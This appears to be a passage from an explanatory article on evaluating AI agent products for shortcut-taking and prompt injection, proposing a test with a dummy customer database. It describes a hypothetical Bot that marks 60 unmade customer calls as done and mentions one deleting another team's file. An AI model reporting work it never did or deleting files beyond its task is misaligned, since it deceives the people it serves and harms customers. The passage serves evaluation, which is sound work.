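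Auto-review and human approvals could also stop some of this behavior, such as the deletion of the other team's file. Less obvious shortcuts are harder to catch. Suppose a sales manager asks a Bot to clear a list of 60 overdue customer calls, and the Bot marks them all as done although nobody has phoned. The list is empty, as the manager asked, and changing a call's status may not look risky. The manager would find out only when a customer complained.

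The tracker separately tests models for prompt injection. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test, although they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A good score on one risk therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on the other, and both apply to a Bot that handles email.

Testing Grok Bot itself would require running tasks like Gray Swan's in the finished product, with its usual mix of models and its approvals turned on. Testers would count the shortcuts that Bots attempted, how many Auto-review stopped, and how many a person approved without noticing the problem. A company could try a small version by giving a Bot a dummy customer database, the list of overdue calls, and no way to make calls, then checking whether the Bot reports that it can't do the job or just empties the list.
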